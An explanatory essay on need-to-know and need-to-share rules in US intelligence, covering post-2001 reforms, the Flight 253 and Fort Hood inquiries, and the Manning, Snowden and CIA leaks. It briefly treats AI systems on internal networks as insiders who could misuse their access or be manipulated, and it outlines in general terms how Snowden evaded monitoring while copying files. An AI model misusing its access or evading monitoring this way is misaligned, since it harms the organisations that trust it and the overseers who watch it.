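# Need-to-Know Versus Need-to-Share: Who Should See Secret Information

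## The two rules and how access was widened after 2001

Need-to-know and need-to-share are two rules for deciding who inside an organisation may see its secrets. Under need-to-know, a vetted person sees a secret only if their work requires it. Under need-to-share, the organisation makes information available to every vetted person who might use it, unless there is a reason to withhold it. The terms come from American intelligence and defence agencies, which relied on need-to-know through the Cold War and moved towards need-to-share after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The agencies tightened access again after the soldier Chelsea Manning, in 2010, and the contractor Edward Snowden, in 2013, leaked large collections of classified documents.

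Manning and Snowden were insiders. An insider is a person or AI system with legitimate access who could misuse it or be manipulated into misusing it. Need-to-know limits how much any one insider can give away, while need-to-share makes it more likely that one of them will notice what scattered facts add up to. Organisations that give AI systems accounts on their internal networks now have to make the same choice about those systems.

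### Levels, clearances and compartments

In the United States, executive orders issued by the president govern classification almost entirely, as Lauren Harper points out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026). The main exception is information about nuclear weapons, which falls under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

Officials classify a document at one of three levels, according to the harm its release would probably do. *Executive Order 13526*, the order in force in 2010, reserves Top Secret for information whose disclosure could cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, Secret for "serious damage", and Confidential for "damage". President Reagan's 1982 order on national security information already used this wording. To read a classified document, a person needs a clearance at its level or higher.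 A clearance is an official finding, after a background investigation, that a person may be trusted with secrets up to a given level.

To read a classified document, a person needs both a clearance at its level and a work-related requirement for that particular document, known as need-to-know. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Information* (2011) contrasts this requirement with "generalized curiosity". An agency can settle the clearance in advance because it concerns only the person. Need-to-know depends on both the person and the document, so the rules require whoever holds the document to decide it for each new pairing. For example, an economist with a Top Secret clearance who studies Venezuelan oil has no work-related need for a Top Secret report on Pakistani missiles, and the colleague who holds the report should refuse her.

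Agencies have two further ways to limit who sees a secret. They can put a set of secrets into a compartment, which people can see only if they are admitted individually, whatever their clearance. This practice, called compartmentation, is meant to keep any one person from holding much of the whole. The CIA, for instance, has sent its very sensitive "blue border" reports over a closed network to readers approved by name. An agency can also stamp a report ORCON, short for "originator controlled", which means that recipients must ask the agency that wrote it before passing it on.

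President George W. Bush's commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, usually called the WMD Commission, criticised both compartments and ORCON in *Information sharing*, a chapter of its 2005 report. It complained that compartments create "unknown islands of information", each personally controlled by a programme manager. It also objected that the ORCON stamp treats the agency that collected a piece of intelligence as its owner.

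### The case for each rule

One argument for need-to-know is that the more people can open a file, the more likely it is that one of them will be willing to betray it. Suppose that one cleared person in 100,000 is willing to betray secrets. A file open to 50 people then has about one chance in 2,000 of having such a reader, while a file open to 450,000 people has a chance of about 99 per cent. The rate is invented, but the real one is certainly above zero. The Congressional Research Service notes that very few people are foreign agents who deceive their investigators, while many more take bribes or turn against their supervisors or government policy. An investigation at the start of a career will not catch someone who changes later.

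Better computer security does not remove the problem either. The name of an agent, or the fact that a code has been broken, fits into a short document, and the Congressional Research Service observes that a reader can memorise it. Blocking downloads does not prevent this, so the only remedy is to let fewer people read the document. The WMD Commission wanted far more sharing, but it still warned that even an inadvertent compromise can lead to the deaths of agents or the loss of a technical system that cost billions of dollars and took more than ten years to acquire.

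Sharing secrets widely may also reduce the supply of secrets worth having. Miller, in *The Death of Secrecy* (2011), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argued that foreign officials speak frankly to American diplomats because they expect few people to read the resulting reports, and stop talking once they expect those reports to appear on the internet. Diplomats, in turn, leave out sensitive passages or move them to secure telephone calls and messages for a single addressee, which analysts cannot search. Miller had slight evidence for this. Two senior Foreign Service officers had said so in confidence, and a third official confirmed that the State Department had issued no new guidance on reporting. The mechanism is plausible but hard to measure, because there is no record of the cables diplomats decide not to write.

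The WMD Commission makes the best argument against need-to-know, which is that the holder of a document on a network cannot judge who needs it. The rule works tolerably when a colleague asks for a file in person and explains why. On a network, the holder posts an item once, and people from other agencies read it later, with questions the holder has never heard of. The commission concluded that the rule, if rigidly applied, is "incompatible with a networked environment", and that users must get everything broadly available on the network within their clearance, subject to privacy rules.

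In counterterrorism, the value of a single item is often not obvious. A visa application or a flight manifest means little until somebody connects it with a telephone number from another agency's files. Combining items that reveal little separately into something that reveals much is called aggregation. The interim director of the National Counterterrorism Center, which pools terrorism reporting from across the government, told the commission that analysts there had to be able to search all intelligence because the terrorist connection is not always obvious. A holder who hasn't seen the related information cannot reliably judge whether someone else needs a document.

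Incentives made the holder's judgement worse. The commission found that, until the push for sharing, officials were held accountable for security failures but not for failing to share. A careful official would therefore refuse in doubtful cases. The commission proposed taking the decision away from the agencies that collected the intelligence. It argued that intelligence belongs to the government and that officials hold it in trust. It even suggested dropping the word "sharing", because the word implies that the sharer owns the information.

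The case for wider access is weakest in assuming that access leads to understanding, when it is at best a precondition. *2009 Galileo Award*, a prize essay on the National Counterterrorism Center's website, called it a "superficially attractive" notion that analysts would discover the threat if they could all see all the information. It objected that the popular phrase "connecting the dots" brings to mind a children's puzzle with numbered dots.

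To limit the risks, the commission wanted strong proof of each user's identity, software to detect unusual behaviour, and inquiries into why a user had opened a particular report. It also suggested considering terminals that could not write to a CD. The commission proposed wide access and close monitoring together, so the fair test of need-to-share is how well they work in combination. American agencies, however, widened access faster than they introduced monitoring.

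### From the 9/11 Commission to a duty to provide

The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that agencies had held many clues to the plot in separate files and had never combined them, partly out of inertia and partly because officials enforced a "wall" between criminal investigators and intelligence officers. The commission blamed the need-to-know system for assuming that the risk of disclosure outweighs the benefit of wider sharing, and it called those Cold War assumptions "no longer appropriate".

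Congress had already removed most of the wall with the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. To promote sharing further, it created a Director of National Intelligence in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The director had the main responsibility for securing "maximum availability" of intelligence across the agencies, as far as national security allowed. Congress also left it to the director to set policies for resolving conflicts between the need to share intelligence and the need to protect sources.

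The act also directed the president to set up an Information Sharing Environment, a set of common policies and technical standards under which federal, state, local and tribal agencies and private companies could exchange information about terrorism. A programme manager would oversee it. The WMD Commission criticised the arrangement because the manager had no budget or executive authority over sharing programmes. It also saw little sense in limiting the system to terrorism information, since analysts could not tell in advance which information was about terrorism.

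President Bush followed with Executive Order 13388 in October 2005. The order required agencies to share terrorism information and created a council of the main agencies, chaired by the programme manager.

The largest change in the rule came in January 2009, in the last days of the Bush administration, when the Director of National Intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 501. The directive makes each intelligence agency a "steward" of what it collects, with a predominant "responsibility to provide". Stewards must open everything they collect and all the analysis they produce to automated search by authorised staff across the agencies, unless the director exempts it. Readers also acquired duties. *Information Sharing and Audit Data*, a summary of the policy from the director's office, lists a "responsibility to discover" information that might help with their assigned mission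 and a "responsibility to request" what they have discovered.

Directive 501 is based on a distinction between discovery (learning that a document exists) and retrieval (being allowed to read it). An earlier version of this idea appears in the report of the WMD Commission, which had asked how an analyst could request something hidden in a closed database without knowing whom to ask. The commission described a catalogue like a library's, with a short summary of each restricted collection, and recommended a point of contact who could decide quickly on access.

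In practice, an analyst runs a search and finds an item that she is not allowed to open. She asks the steward for it, and the steward grants or refuses the request. If she thinks a refusal is wrong, she can dispute it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sensitive Review Board and Information Sharing Dispute Resolution Process* (2009) set out the procedure for doing so four months after the directive.

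This addresses much of the commission's argument about networks, because the person who knows the question can do the search while the person who knows the source's vulnerability still controls who reads the material. But a catalogue entry can itself give a secret away, and the commission conceded that some summaries would be too sensitive to circulate. The analyst also still has to recognise from a title or summary that an item matters, which is difficult when its value lies in a detail several pages in.

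Officials have sometimes described such designs as a way to escape the tradeoff. Stone (2011), the intelligence agencies' information-sharing executive, rejected the word "balance" in testimony titled *Statement for the Record* because it implies that more sharing means less protection. Stone argued that both should increase together, through better identification of users, finer control of access and constant auditing. This argument is persuasive for bulk theft, which leaves a trail on the system, but much less so for a name that someone reads once and remembers.

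### SIPRNet and the State Department's cables

Directive 501 bound the intelligence agencies, but Manning copied documents from SIPRNet, a Defense Department network that worked more simply. The department built it in the mid-1990s as a kind of classified internet for information up to Secret. According to the department's Senate testimony, *Joint Statement for the Record* (Takai and Ferguson, 2011), SIPRNet linked about 2,000 department locations and had between 400,000 and 500,000 Defense Department users, all of whom needed a Secret clearance. It also connected to classified networks elsewhere in the government, so its full readership was larger.

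Each unit or office on SIPRNet ran its own local network and chose what to show to the rest. Most of the material was on web pages with search engines. A user searched by subject and got links to whatever any connected agency had left open to them. Thomas Ferguson, a senior Pentagon intelligence official, said the material included operational, financial and personnel data as well as intelligence, in the hearing that the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs published as *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (2012).

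The owner of each site decided who could enter, usually with a password. Passwords suit a small office, but on a network this size they meant administering thousands of accounts, with no easy way to tell who should have one. Takai and Ferguson conceded that a large amount of data had "little or no access controls", so anyone who found a document in those collections could also open it. Users in the war zones could also copy files to CDs, because they had to move data quickly between American and allied systems. Ferguson told the senators that the department had knowingly taken that risk for the sake of speed.

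Takai and Ferguson expected new identity cards to make it technically possible for the department to match each user's access to their job, but they doubted that this would narrow access very far. Somebody would have to define all the roles and decide what each one needs. A financial analyst could do without most intelligence reports, but a general intelligence analyst or an operational planner would still need "enormous amounts of data". This is the WMD Commission's problem again, applied to job roles instead of single documents.

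The State Department's cables reached SIPRNet through a database called Net-Centric Diplomacy. Cables are messages between Washington and American embassies, and they include candid assessments of foreign governments. According to Kennedy (2011), in *Statement of Ambassador Patrick Kennedy*, the department had long shared them by another route, sending them automatically to more than 65 agencies. Each agency supplied a profile of what it wanted and passed the cables on to its own staff. But The Foreign Service Journal (2005) reported that State's computers did not link to those of other agencies, and the department's acting chief information officer wanted to make full use of existing interagency networks.

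Patrick Kennedy, the State Department's under secretary for management, told the Senate committee that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had asked for the cables on SIPRNet and had paid for the work. State set up the database in 2006 and did not try to choose individual readers. Kennedy thought it would be a "grave mistake" for diplomats to decide which private or lieutenant in another department should see which cable, and that the receiving agency should control access by its own people.

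That division of labour is reasonable if the receiving agency does its part. On SIPRNet the Defense Department let each site's owner control access, and the testimony is inconsistent about whose site this was. Kennedy called it a Defense Department database at one point in the hearing and State's own database of cables at another. State relied on the Pentagon to apply need-to-know, the Pentagon relied on site owners, and nobody applied it to the cables on the open network. The database also could not detect unauthorised downloading, according to Federal News Network's *State database flaws possibly linked to WikiLeaksd* (2011), which summarised a *Washington Post* investigation.

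Accounts also differ on what State meant to put in the database. Kennedy described a selected portion of the cables. The Foreign Service Journal (2011), drawing on the same *Post* investigation, blamed design flaws and confused users for filling the database with material "never meant to be shared outside the department". Both may be right, since State could have selected cables by category while cable writers mislabelled them. Kennedy's call for better training in using distribution labels suggests that some writers did mislabel cables.

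The database held some 250,000 cables. Kennedy testified that over the same period State sent 2.4 million cables to the same 65 agencies through its other systems. The mass disclosure came from the database, where a single user could search and copy the whole collection. One case proves little, but this one suggests that the number of documents an agency shares matters less than how many any one reader can access.

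### Exposure and fragmentation

This history involves two harms, exposure and fragmentation. Exposure is the damage that one disloyal or deceived insider can do by revealing or corrupting the information they can reach. It grows with the number of readers and the amount each can see. Fragmentation is the damage that results when related pieces of information stay with people who never see one another's, so nobody can put them together. Exposure is far easier to count, because investigators can list the documents and date the downloads after a leak. Fragmentation is usually discovered only when an attack or a blunder prompts someone to review the files, so the record omits the cases that nobody traced. Any comparison of the two rules has to account for those missing cases.

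A deceiver can exploit either rule. When access is wide, someone trying to extract secrets needs to deceive only one of hundreds of thousands of readers, and a falsehood planted once can reach them all. Narrow access leaves fewer people to convince, and they may never meet the colleague who holds the contrary evidence. The WMD Commission found both problems in the intelligence on Iraq. Agencies failed to recall reports from a source they had already judged a fabricator, so the false reports stayed in circulation. Early doubts about another informant, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball who had described mobile biological weapons laboratories, did not circulate widely among the analysts who relied on him.

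## Inquiries into attacks that shared information did not prevent

Two attacks late in 2009 tested the wider access to information that American agencies had introduced after 2001. On November 5, Major Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood, a military base in Texas. On December 25, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up Northwest Airlines Flight 253 as it approached Detroit. His bomb caught fire but did not explode, and people on board overpowered him. In both cases, government offices already held information pointing to the attacker, but nobody had combined it.

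Official inquiries found four kinds of causes. Some officials could not get a record they needed, and others could have opened it but did not. Search tools failed to link one record to another. Nobody had the job of acting on what the records showed. Wider access directly addresses only the first cause, so it matters how much of each failure was due to it.

### The airliner plot

The information that named Abdulmutallab came from his father. On November 18, 2009, the father told officers at the American embassy in Nigeria that he feared extremists had influenced his son, who planned to stay in Yemen. The embassy sent a warning cable to several agencies, and the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) opened a record on the son. CIA officers also drafted a report with his biographic details.

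Other reports showed the danger but lacked the full name. They covered the plans of al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen and mentioned a Nigerian associate of Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American-born preacher there. According to the Intelligence Community Review Panel's *Report to the Director of National Intelligence* (2010), written by four current and former security officials, these fragments could have been connected before the attack.

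The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists fourteen points of failure. Sorted by main cause, they look like this:

| Main cause | Points of failure |
|---|---|
| Officials could not get a report | The CIA did not distribute reports to all its own relevant offices; the CIA did not send a key report to other agencies until after the attack; an FBI analyst could not open relevant reports |
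| Officials had access but did not make the connection | CIA counterterrorism analysts did not connect the reports; NCTC analysts did not connect them; analysts did not connect reports that partly identified Abdulmutallab; analysts concentrated on threats inside Yemen |
| Searches failed | The State Department missed his visa and did not revoke it; a CIA regional division did not search other databases; a CIA counterterrorism office ran too limited a name search |
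| Nobody was responsible | NCTC's watchlist office did no research of its own |
| Other | Officials applied the watchlist standard too rigidly; the National Security Agency (NSA) did not nominate a partly identified man for the list; the NSA did not pursue chances to collect more |

Several points could go in more than one row, but only three are mainly about people who lacked a report. The committee does not describe an official refusing a request on need-to-know grounds in any of the three. The FBI analyst's misconfigured computer profile hid reports that were in the FBI's own systems. Inside the CIA, the committee found "no intent to limit access", but the distribution process missed some offices. A rule allowing more sharing would not have fixed these delivery failures.

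The CIA's unsent report is the best evidence for wider access. The committee thought officers outside the CIA and NCTC who followed Yemen might have made the connection if they had received the report. It wanted the CIA to open its operational messages to analysts at other agencies who needed them. It also asked the Director of National Intelligence to consider giving every counterterrorism analyst all counterterrorism intelligence. The committee stood by one of its proposals to expand access despite the review panel's opposition.

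Senators Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr pointed out, in additional views attached to the committee's report, that the CIA and NCTC could both see all the relevant reporting and both missed the threat. Adding a third or fourth group of readers helps most when that group is likely to make different mistakes. But analysts at NCTC, the CIA and the NSA were all concentrating on attacks inside Yemen, and new readers with the same priorities would probably have overlooked the same reports.

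Officials disagreed about whether to call this a failure of sharing. The White House (2010), in a review of its own agencies, concluded that the analysts who needed the information "were not prevented from accessing it". Feinstein and Bond, the Senate committee's chairman and vice chairman, said that CIA material and signals intelligence never reached the proper places. Both statements can be true, because the White House was considering whether analysts at the CIA and NCTC could have opened the reports, while the senators were considering whether the reports reached everyone who should have had them.

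Poor searches did more harm than restricted access to files. A State Department officer left one letter out of Abdulmutallab's name, so a search did not show that he held a valid American visa. The officer could have used a search that tolerates misspellings or searched by passport number, but did not. The CIA ran one name check in a system that contained only CIA messages and found nothing. The Intelligence Community Review Panel counted more than 28 databases and systems at NCTC, most with a separate log-on. Analysts had to search them one at a time and compare the results themselves. They could not search for everyone who had both a possible link to the Yemeni branch and an American visa.

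Responsibility was just as scattered. The panel found that officers at each step towards the watchlist assumed someone else had done the research. The CIA's watchlist staff thought the regional division had already searched for damaging information. NCTC's staff relied on the nominating agency, and the centre that kept the final list relied on the nominations it received. Congress had created NCTC to bring all terrorism intelligence together, but NCTC told the Senate committee that no one agency had sole responsibility for linking related pieces of intelligence. Its daily threat reports tracked only the most serious threats, and no single office examined the rest. Wide access may even encourage people to assume that someone else is responsible, since an analyst who knows that several agencies can read a report can easily suppose that one of them is following it up.

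### Fort Hood

The Fort Hood shooting is a better argument for wider access, because one investigator lacked important records. The main accounts are *A Ticking Time Bomb* (Lieberman and Collins, 2011), written for the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, and the 2012 report of the Webster Commission, which former FBI director William Webster led at the request of the FBI's director at the time.

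The Army and the FBI each knew something alarming about Hasan. Fellow officers had heard him justify suicide bombings in class, and two described him as a "ticking time bomb", but his written evaluations praised his research on Islam as useful to national security. The FBI knew that he was writing to Aulaqi, a preacher whom its Joint Terrorism Task Force in San Diego was investigating. The task force, which includes staff on loan from other agencies, acquired 16 messages from Hasan and two replies between December 2008 and June 2009.

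San Diego sent the first two messages to the Washington task force in January 2009 and asked for an inquiry. More than six weeks later, Washington gave the job to an investigator on loan from a Defense Department agency that deals with fraud and waste. He started on the last day of the 90-day limit and finished in four hours. He read the evaluations, interviewed nobody, and concluded that Hasan was writing to Aulaqi for research.

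The later messages were in an FBI database open only to staff whom the FBI judged to need it. The investigator had no access and did not know the database existed, while San Diego assumed he could and would search it. Lieberman and Collins partly blamed this lack of access for the FBI's failure to link Hasan's first messages to the later ones.

Yet the investigator needed the messages for his task, which was to assess Hasan's contact with Aulaqi. Need-to-know, properly applied, would have given them to him without opening the database to anyone else. It failed because the people who controlled access did not realise that he lacked it, and he did not know what to ask for. Directive 501 separates discovery from retrieval for situations like this. A search that showed him that further messages existed, and whom to ask for them, would have been enough.

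Secrecy did more direct harm when the investigator decided against interviews. He expected Hasan's superiors to brief their own superiors, which might expose the Aulaqi investigation, and he worried about damaging Hasan's career. As a result, the officers who knew how Hasan behaved never learned about the messages, and the FBI never heard what those officers thought of him. This is the clearest example of fragmentation in either case, but it too had a narrow remedy. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee observed that the FBI could have arranged interviews under a pretext or through Army counterintelligence.

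Access alone achieved little in San Diego. Staff there had the database and reviewed all 18 messages, but they never connected the later ones to the two that had worried them. The Webster Commission explains why the connection was easy to miss. Two people were reviewing the material from the Aulaqi investigation, and they went through 7,143 documents between Hasan's first message and his last, or 65 to 70 per working day. The database did not automatically link a new message to earlier ones from the same sender. A reviewer had to remember the name, keep notes or run a search, and the San Diego agent never searched for further messages from Hasan.

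The commission found that a full-text search for Hasan's email address returned only half of the messages, while a search by participant returned them all. Staff had received no formal training on the system before the shooting. However, the commission did not think that the lack of a single search across all the FBI's databases had directly affected the case.

The inquiry ended because nobody was required to settle the disagreement between the San Diego and Washington offices. San Diego had sent its request as a "discretionary lead", which let Washington decide what to do, if anything. The San Diego agent thought the result was "slim" and had a colleague complain. Washington defended its work and asked for evidence of terrorist links. Neither office took the dispute to headquarters.

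Access to the database might have changed the outcome, since a long one-sided correspondence is harder to explain as research than two messages. But agents in San Diego had that correspondence and did not see the pattern. The Army could also have prevented the attack without the FBI's help. Lieberman and Collins judged that Hasan's conduct at work gave his superiors enough reason to discipline or discharge him.

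### What officers said about their work

The Intelligence Community Review Panel looked at both attacks and heard from about 300 officials in some 70 interviews and meetings. The officials talked more about information overload than about being denied access. Thousands of intelligence messages arrived each day, and the panel compared the problem to the one in Roberta Wohlstetter's classic study of Pearl Harbor, in which the signals of an attack were lost in noise. Several analysts in the Abdulmutallab case similarly told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that they struggled to fit searches of so much material around their daily work.

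Under these conditions, more access can make an analyst's job harder, because every new source adds reports to read and most of them are irrelevant. In the response to the airliner plot, watchlist nominations rose sharply and warnings became so common that the panel feared the agencies were also creating a noise problem.

Some officers also had reasons to hold information back. They told the panel that rivalry between agencies had played no direct part in either case. The panel was sceptical, because NCTC and the CIA's counterterrorism centre were competing for primacy on many issues, including who led on items for the president's daily intelligence briefing. It had firmer evidence that legal caution held officers back. Hasan and Aulaqi were both Americans, and special rules limit what intelligence officers may do with information about Americans. Some officers feared being reprimanded for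 breaking these rules, and the panel sensed that many already had the authority they thought they lacked. It attributed numerous missed opportunities to this confusion. A need-to-share policy would not remove the problem, because the rules protect privacy and apply however many people hold clearances.

These accounts come from people explaining failures in their own organisations to a panel that the Director of National Intelligence had appointed. Blaming old software and heavy workloads is more comfortable than blaming a colleague's decision to withhold information. The panel also had less evidence about Fort Hood, because the FBI asked it not to interview field agents who might be witnesses at Hasan's trial.

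With those limits, the panel agreed with earlier reviews that information sharing was not a significant factor in either attack. The Congressional Research Service read the same two cases as proof that serious obstacles to sharing remained. The panel's conclusion fits the airliner plot well but is too strong for Fort Hood, where the investigator could not see the later messages and the Army never learned of any of them.

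### Successes credited to sharing

Supporters of wider access can point to plots that the authorities stopped. The best known is Najibullah Zazi's plan to bomb the New York subway, for which the FBI arrested him in September 2009. *Ten Years After 9/11* (Baird Budinger and Smith, 2011) describes how FBI agents and New York detectives watched him together, while an information-sharing centre in Colorado helped federal officials in Denver with analysis. Zazi had trained with explosives in Pakistan and bought large amounts of hydrogen peroxide from beauty shops. He pleaded guilty in February 2010.

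The agencies did cooperate, but the evidence for crediting sharing is weak. Baird Budinger and Smith relied mostly on press reports and on praise from senior officials, including Dennis Blair, then Director of National Intelligence, who called the case a "prime example" of new cooperation a week before the attempt on Flight 253. They were testifying for the Markle Task Force, a private group whose proposals had helped to shape the sharing policies, so they were in effect judging their own advice. Their account describes wiretaps, surveillance and a court-ordered search of a known suspect, but does not identify any information that the old rules would have kept from the investigators. Agencies can work together on one suspect under need-to-know, because everyone assigned to the case needs the file.

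Baird Budinger and Smith gave a more exact account of Faisal Shahzad, who tried to set off a car bomb in Times Square on May 1, 2010. Two days later the FBI asked to add him to the No Fly List, and within about an hour and a half all the relevant agencies and airlines had been told. Shahzad still boarded a plane to Dubai because the airline had last checked its passengers against that morning's list. Border officers then found his name on the final manifest and took him off the plane. In this case the timeline does show that sharing mattered, but the agencies shared only a single name, and it helped them catch Shahzad after his bomb had already failed.

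Joseph Lieberman told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which he chaired, of another case, in which a chemical supplier in North Carolina warned the FBI about purchases by a student in Texas who turned out to be building bombs. The case is a good reason to encourage companies to report what they see, but it is little help in deciding how many cleared officials should be able to read the government's secrets.

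### What an inquiry cannot see

An inquiry's staff start with the attacker's name and work backwards, so they know which reports to compare, while the analysts had to discover this for themselves. The 18 messages between Hasan and Aulaqi made up about one in 400 of the documents that San Diego reviewed in those six months, and nothing marked them as the ones that would matter. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight, and officials told it repeatedly that other threats had seemed more pressing at the time.

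Connecting several reports is also harder than finding one. The Webster Commission cites research in which trained reviewers identified only about 75 per cent of relevant documents. At that rate, if the chance of missing each report is independent, a reader who must recognise two reports to detect a plot will succeed about 56 per cent of the time, and one who must recognise four will succeed about 32 per cent of the time. An inquiry that lists four missed reports can make the failure look like four acts of carelessness, even though a competent reader with full access would usually have missed at least one.

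Inquiries also do not count the false alarms that a more sensitive system would have raised. According to the Intelligence Community Review Panel, more than 1.2 million travellers try to enter the United States every day. A rule that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of them would flag more than 120 people a day by mistake. The panel expected looser watchlist standards to cause a surge in such errors, and each one takes time an analyst could spend on a real lead.

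Hindsight therefore tends to exaggerate what wider access would have achieved. Examining only attacks that were not prevented creates a bias in the other direction. Suppose that under the old rules agencies would have missed ten plots, six because people could not see the records and four for other reasons. If wider access then exposes all six, inquiries will examine only the remaining four and find that access was not the problem in any of them. The numbers are invented, but the pattern would appear after any reform that worked. Flight 253 and Fort Hood show that access was often not enough, but they cannot show how many attacks wider access prevented.

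## Inquiries into mass leaks by insiders

Chelsea Manning was copying files from SIPRNet while officials were still investigating Fort Hood and Flight 253. Her leak and later leaks gave critics of need-to-share measurable harm to point to, and many of them blamed the new sharing rules. That charge combines several problems. An insider can do great damage because too many people can open a file, each person can open too many files, administrators have special technical rights, or nobody is watching. The cases differ in which of these mattered most.

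### Manning

Manning was a junior Army intelligence analyst at a base near Baghdad. According to an Army appeals court opinion published by FindLaw, her job was to download and index reports of attacks and other significant events, then plot them on maps by location and threat. The court called her, by all accounts, an excellent analyst for her rank. Before using SIPRNet, she promised in writing to use it only for authorised purposes and to protect classified information. Little else limited her access, because the owners of many collections had left them open to every user.

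Manning gave three large collections to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. According to Takai and Ferguson, the site released the first files on the war in Afghanistan in July 2010, 400,000 reports from Iraq in October, and the first diplomatic cables in November. In a statement to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, Senator Susan Collins counted 260,000 cables and 90,000 intelligence reports, which were apparently the Afghan files. By these counts, Manning took about 750,000 documents. The charges brought by the U.S. Army (2011) cover the period from November 1, 2009 to May 27, 2010.

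More than half of those documents were reports from Iraq, the kind of material Manning handled every day. A strict need-to-know rule would still have given her access to many of them, but not to most of the cables, because an analyst of attacks around Baghdad did not need an ambassador's opinion of politicians in Ecuador. Collins wanted a system like this, in which staff see what their position requires and ask a supervisor for anything else. But Manning's job was close to that of the general intelligence analyst who, Takai and Ferguson warned, would need enormous amounts of data under any such system.

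The speed of the copying should have exposed her. Reading 250,000 cables at a minute each would take more than two years of full-time work, so someone who collects that many in a few months can't be reading them all. Collins pointed out that her own credit card company could spot an unusual charge almost instantly, while the military missed more than a quarter of a million downloads in under nine months. A 2007 law had already required the intelligence agencies to install some auditing tools. Takai and Ferguson summarised two internal Pentagon studies, which found that the department had little ability to detect abnormal behaviour on its classified networks and that units in the field relied too much on CDs and other removable media.

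Security in Manning's own unit was also poor. Captain Thomas Cherepko, the officer responsible for protecting its computer systems, testified that he only occasionally visited the secure room where the analysts worked, to fix equipment or collect officers for lunch. Alexa O'Brien, a journalist who covered the case, recorded that Cherepko had seen music files on the shared classified drive and admitted that the room had no security officer. A general later admonished him for failing to ensure that the brigade's systems were properly certified. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Inside the Ring*, an Army report also found that lapses in personnel procedures had allowed Manning to stay in the service and keep her access.

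None of these people or systems caught Manning. She confided in Adrian Lamo, a former hacker, who told Army counterintelligence, according to The Black Vault, an online archive of government records. The Army confined her on May 29, 2010. If she had kept quiet, investigators would have had to start from the published documents and a list of several hundred thousand SIPRNet users.

### Snowden

Edward Snowden, by contrast, was a privileged user, with technical rights that ordinary users don't have. From 2009 he worked mostly for Dell, an NSA contractor, and in March 2012 he moved to the agency's site in Hawaii as a systems administrator. His work there included moving large numbers of files between servers. The fullest official account of what he did next is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), which is heavily redacted.

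According to the committee, Snowden began mass downloads on July 12, 2012, and none of his methods required advanced skill. He started with two ordinary programs that administrators used to fetch many files over slow connections. He gave the programs lists of addresses on internal NSA sites and other agencies' classified pages, and sometimes wrote short scripts to generate the lists. If pages were numbered in order, a script could collect them all. Later he used his administrator's rights to search colleagues' personal network drives. He also persuaded several co-workers to give him their security credentials, which gave him access to material his own account could not reach. One of those co-workers later lost their clearance and resigned.

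Snowden's copying triggered no alert about abnormal traffic in the NSA's systems because administrators routinely moved large amounts of data. Another administrator noticed that Snowden's drive held far more than most people's and asked why, and Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his job. In late August 2012 he obtained a hybrid desktop machine that left a gap in the agency's controls, the details of which remain secret. He needed no special approval because such machines were common at the site.

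In March 2013 he moved to another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, as an analyst of foreign computer networks. The job gave him access to more documents, but his new desk lacked the hybrid machine, so he drove 20 minutes back to his old office after hours to remove files. In May, having evaded every technical control, as Manning had, he asked for medical leave and flew to Hong Kong. Booz Allen began looking for him on June 3 and reported him to NSA security on June 5, the day the first newspaper article appeared.

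Officials had missed earlier chances to look at him more closely. The CIA, where he had worked before, put a warning in the shared clearance database after the NSA had checked it. A contractor that reinvestigated him in 2011 did not verify his CIA employment or speak to his supervisors there, and the only character references it found were his mother and his girlfriend. The committee was unsure whether the NSA would have treated him differently if it had seen the CIA's warning.

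In the background to a 2016 audit of the NSA's security reforms, the Department of Defense Inspector General put the loss at about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013. The start date is a few weeks later than the House Intelligence Committee's, probably because Snowden collected files inside the network before he began removing them. The committee's press release, *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016), calls the total an estimate.

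Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who received Snowden's documents, disputed the number, among other claims, in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*. He quoted the NSA's director at the time, who said the agency could count only what Snowden had touched and "what he may have downloaded". The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency had said officials assumed Snowden took everything he could access. The figure may therefore better reflect how much one administrator could access than how much Snowden took.

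Gellman also accused the committee of getting simple facts wrong. Its summary claimed that Snowden never earned the equivalent of a high school diploma, but Gellman gave the diploma's number and date. The committee also claimed that Snowden left Army training because of shin splints, but Gellman cited Army records of stress fractures in both legs. The full review, released three months later, acknowledged some of the contrary evidence in its footnotes, but its summary still made both claims. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) recounts that Snowden told his followers the full review contained obvious falsehoods.

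Gellman is not neutral, as he acknowledged, but his corrections are good reason to distrust the committee's account of Snowden's character. The committee interviewed neither Snowden nor his co-workers. It relied on officials who had read reports of other people's interviews, to avoid disturbing a future trial. Its description of the downloads is more reliable because it rests partly on the NSA's forensic work, and few of Gellman's objections concern that description.

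The committee thought fairly simple measures would have greatly reduced or stopped the theft. The NSA could have detected misuse of the download programs, disabled removable media for staff who did not need them, and required two people for any transfer to such media. These measures would not have stopped analysts from reading other agencies' reports.

### The CIA's hacking tools

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing descriptions of programs that the CIA used to break into computers. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in spring 2016. The range is so wide because the network on which developers wrote these programs had no monitoring of user activity and no robust way to audit its servers. The CIA learned of the loss only when WikiLeaks announced it, about a year after the theft.

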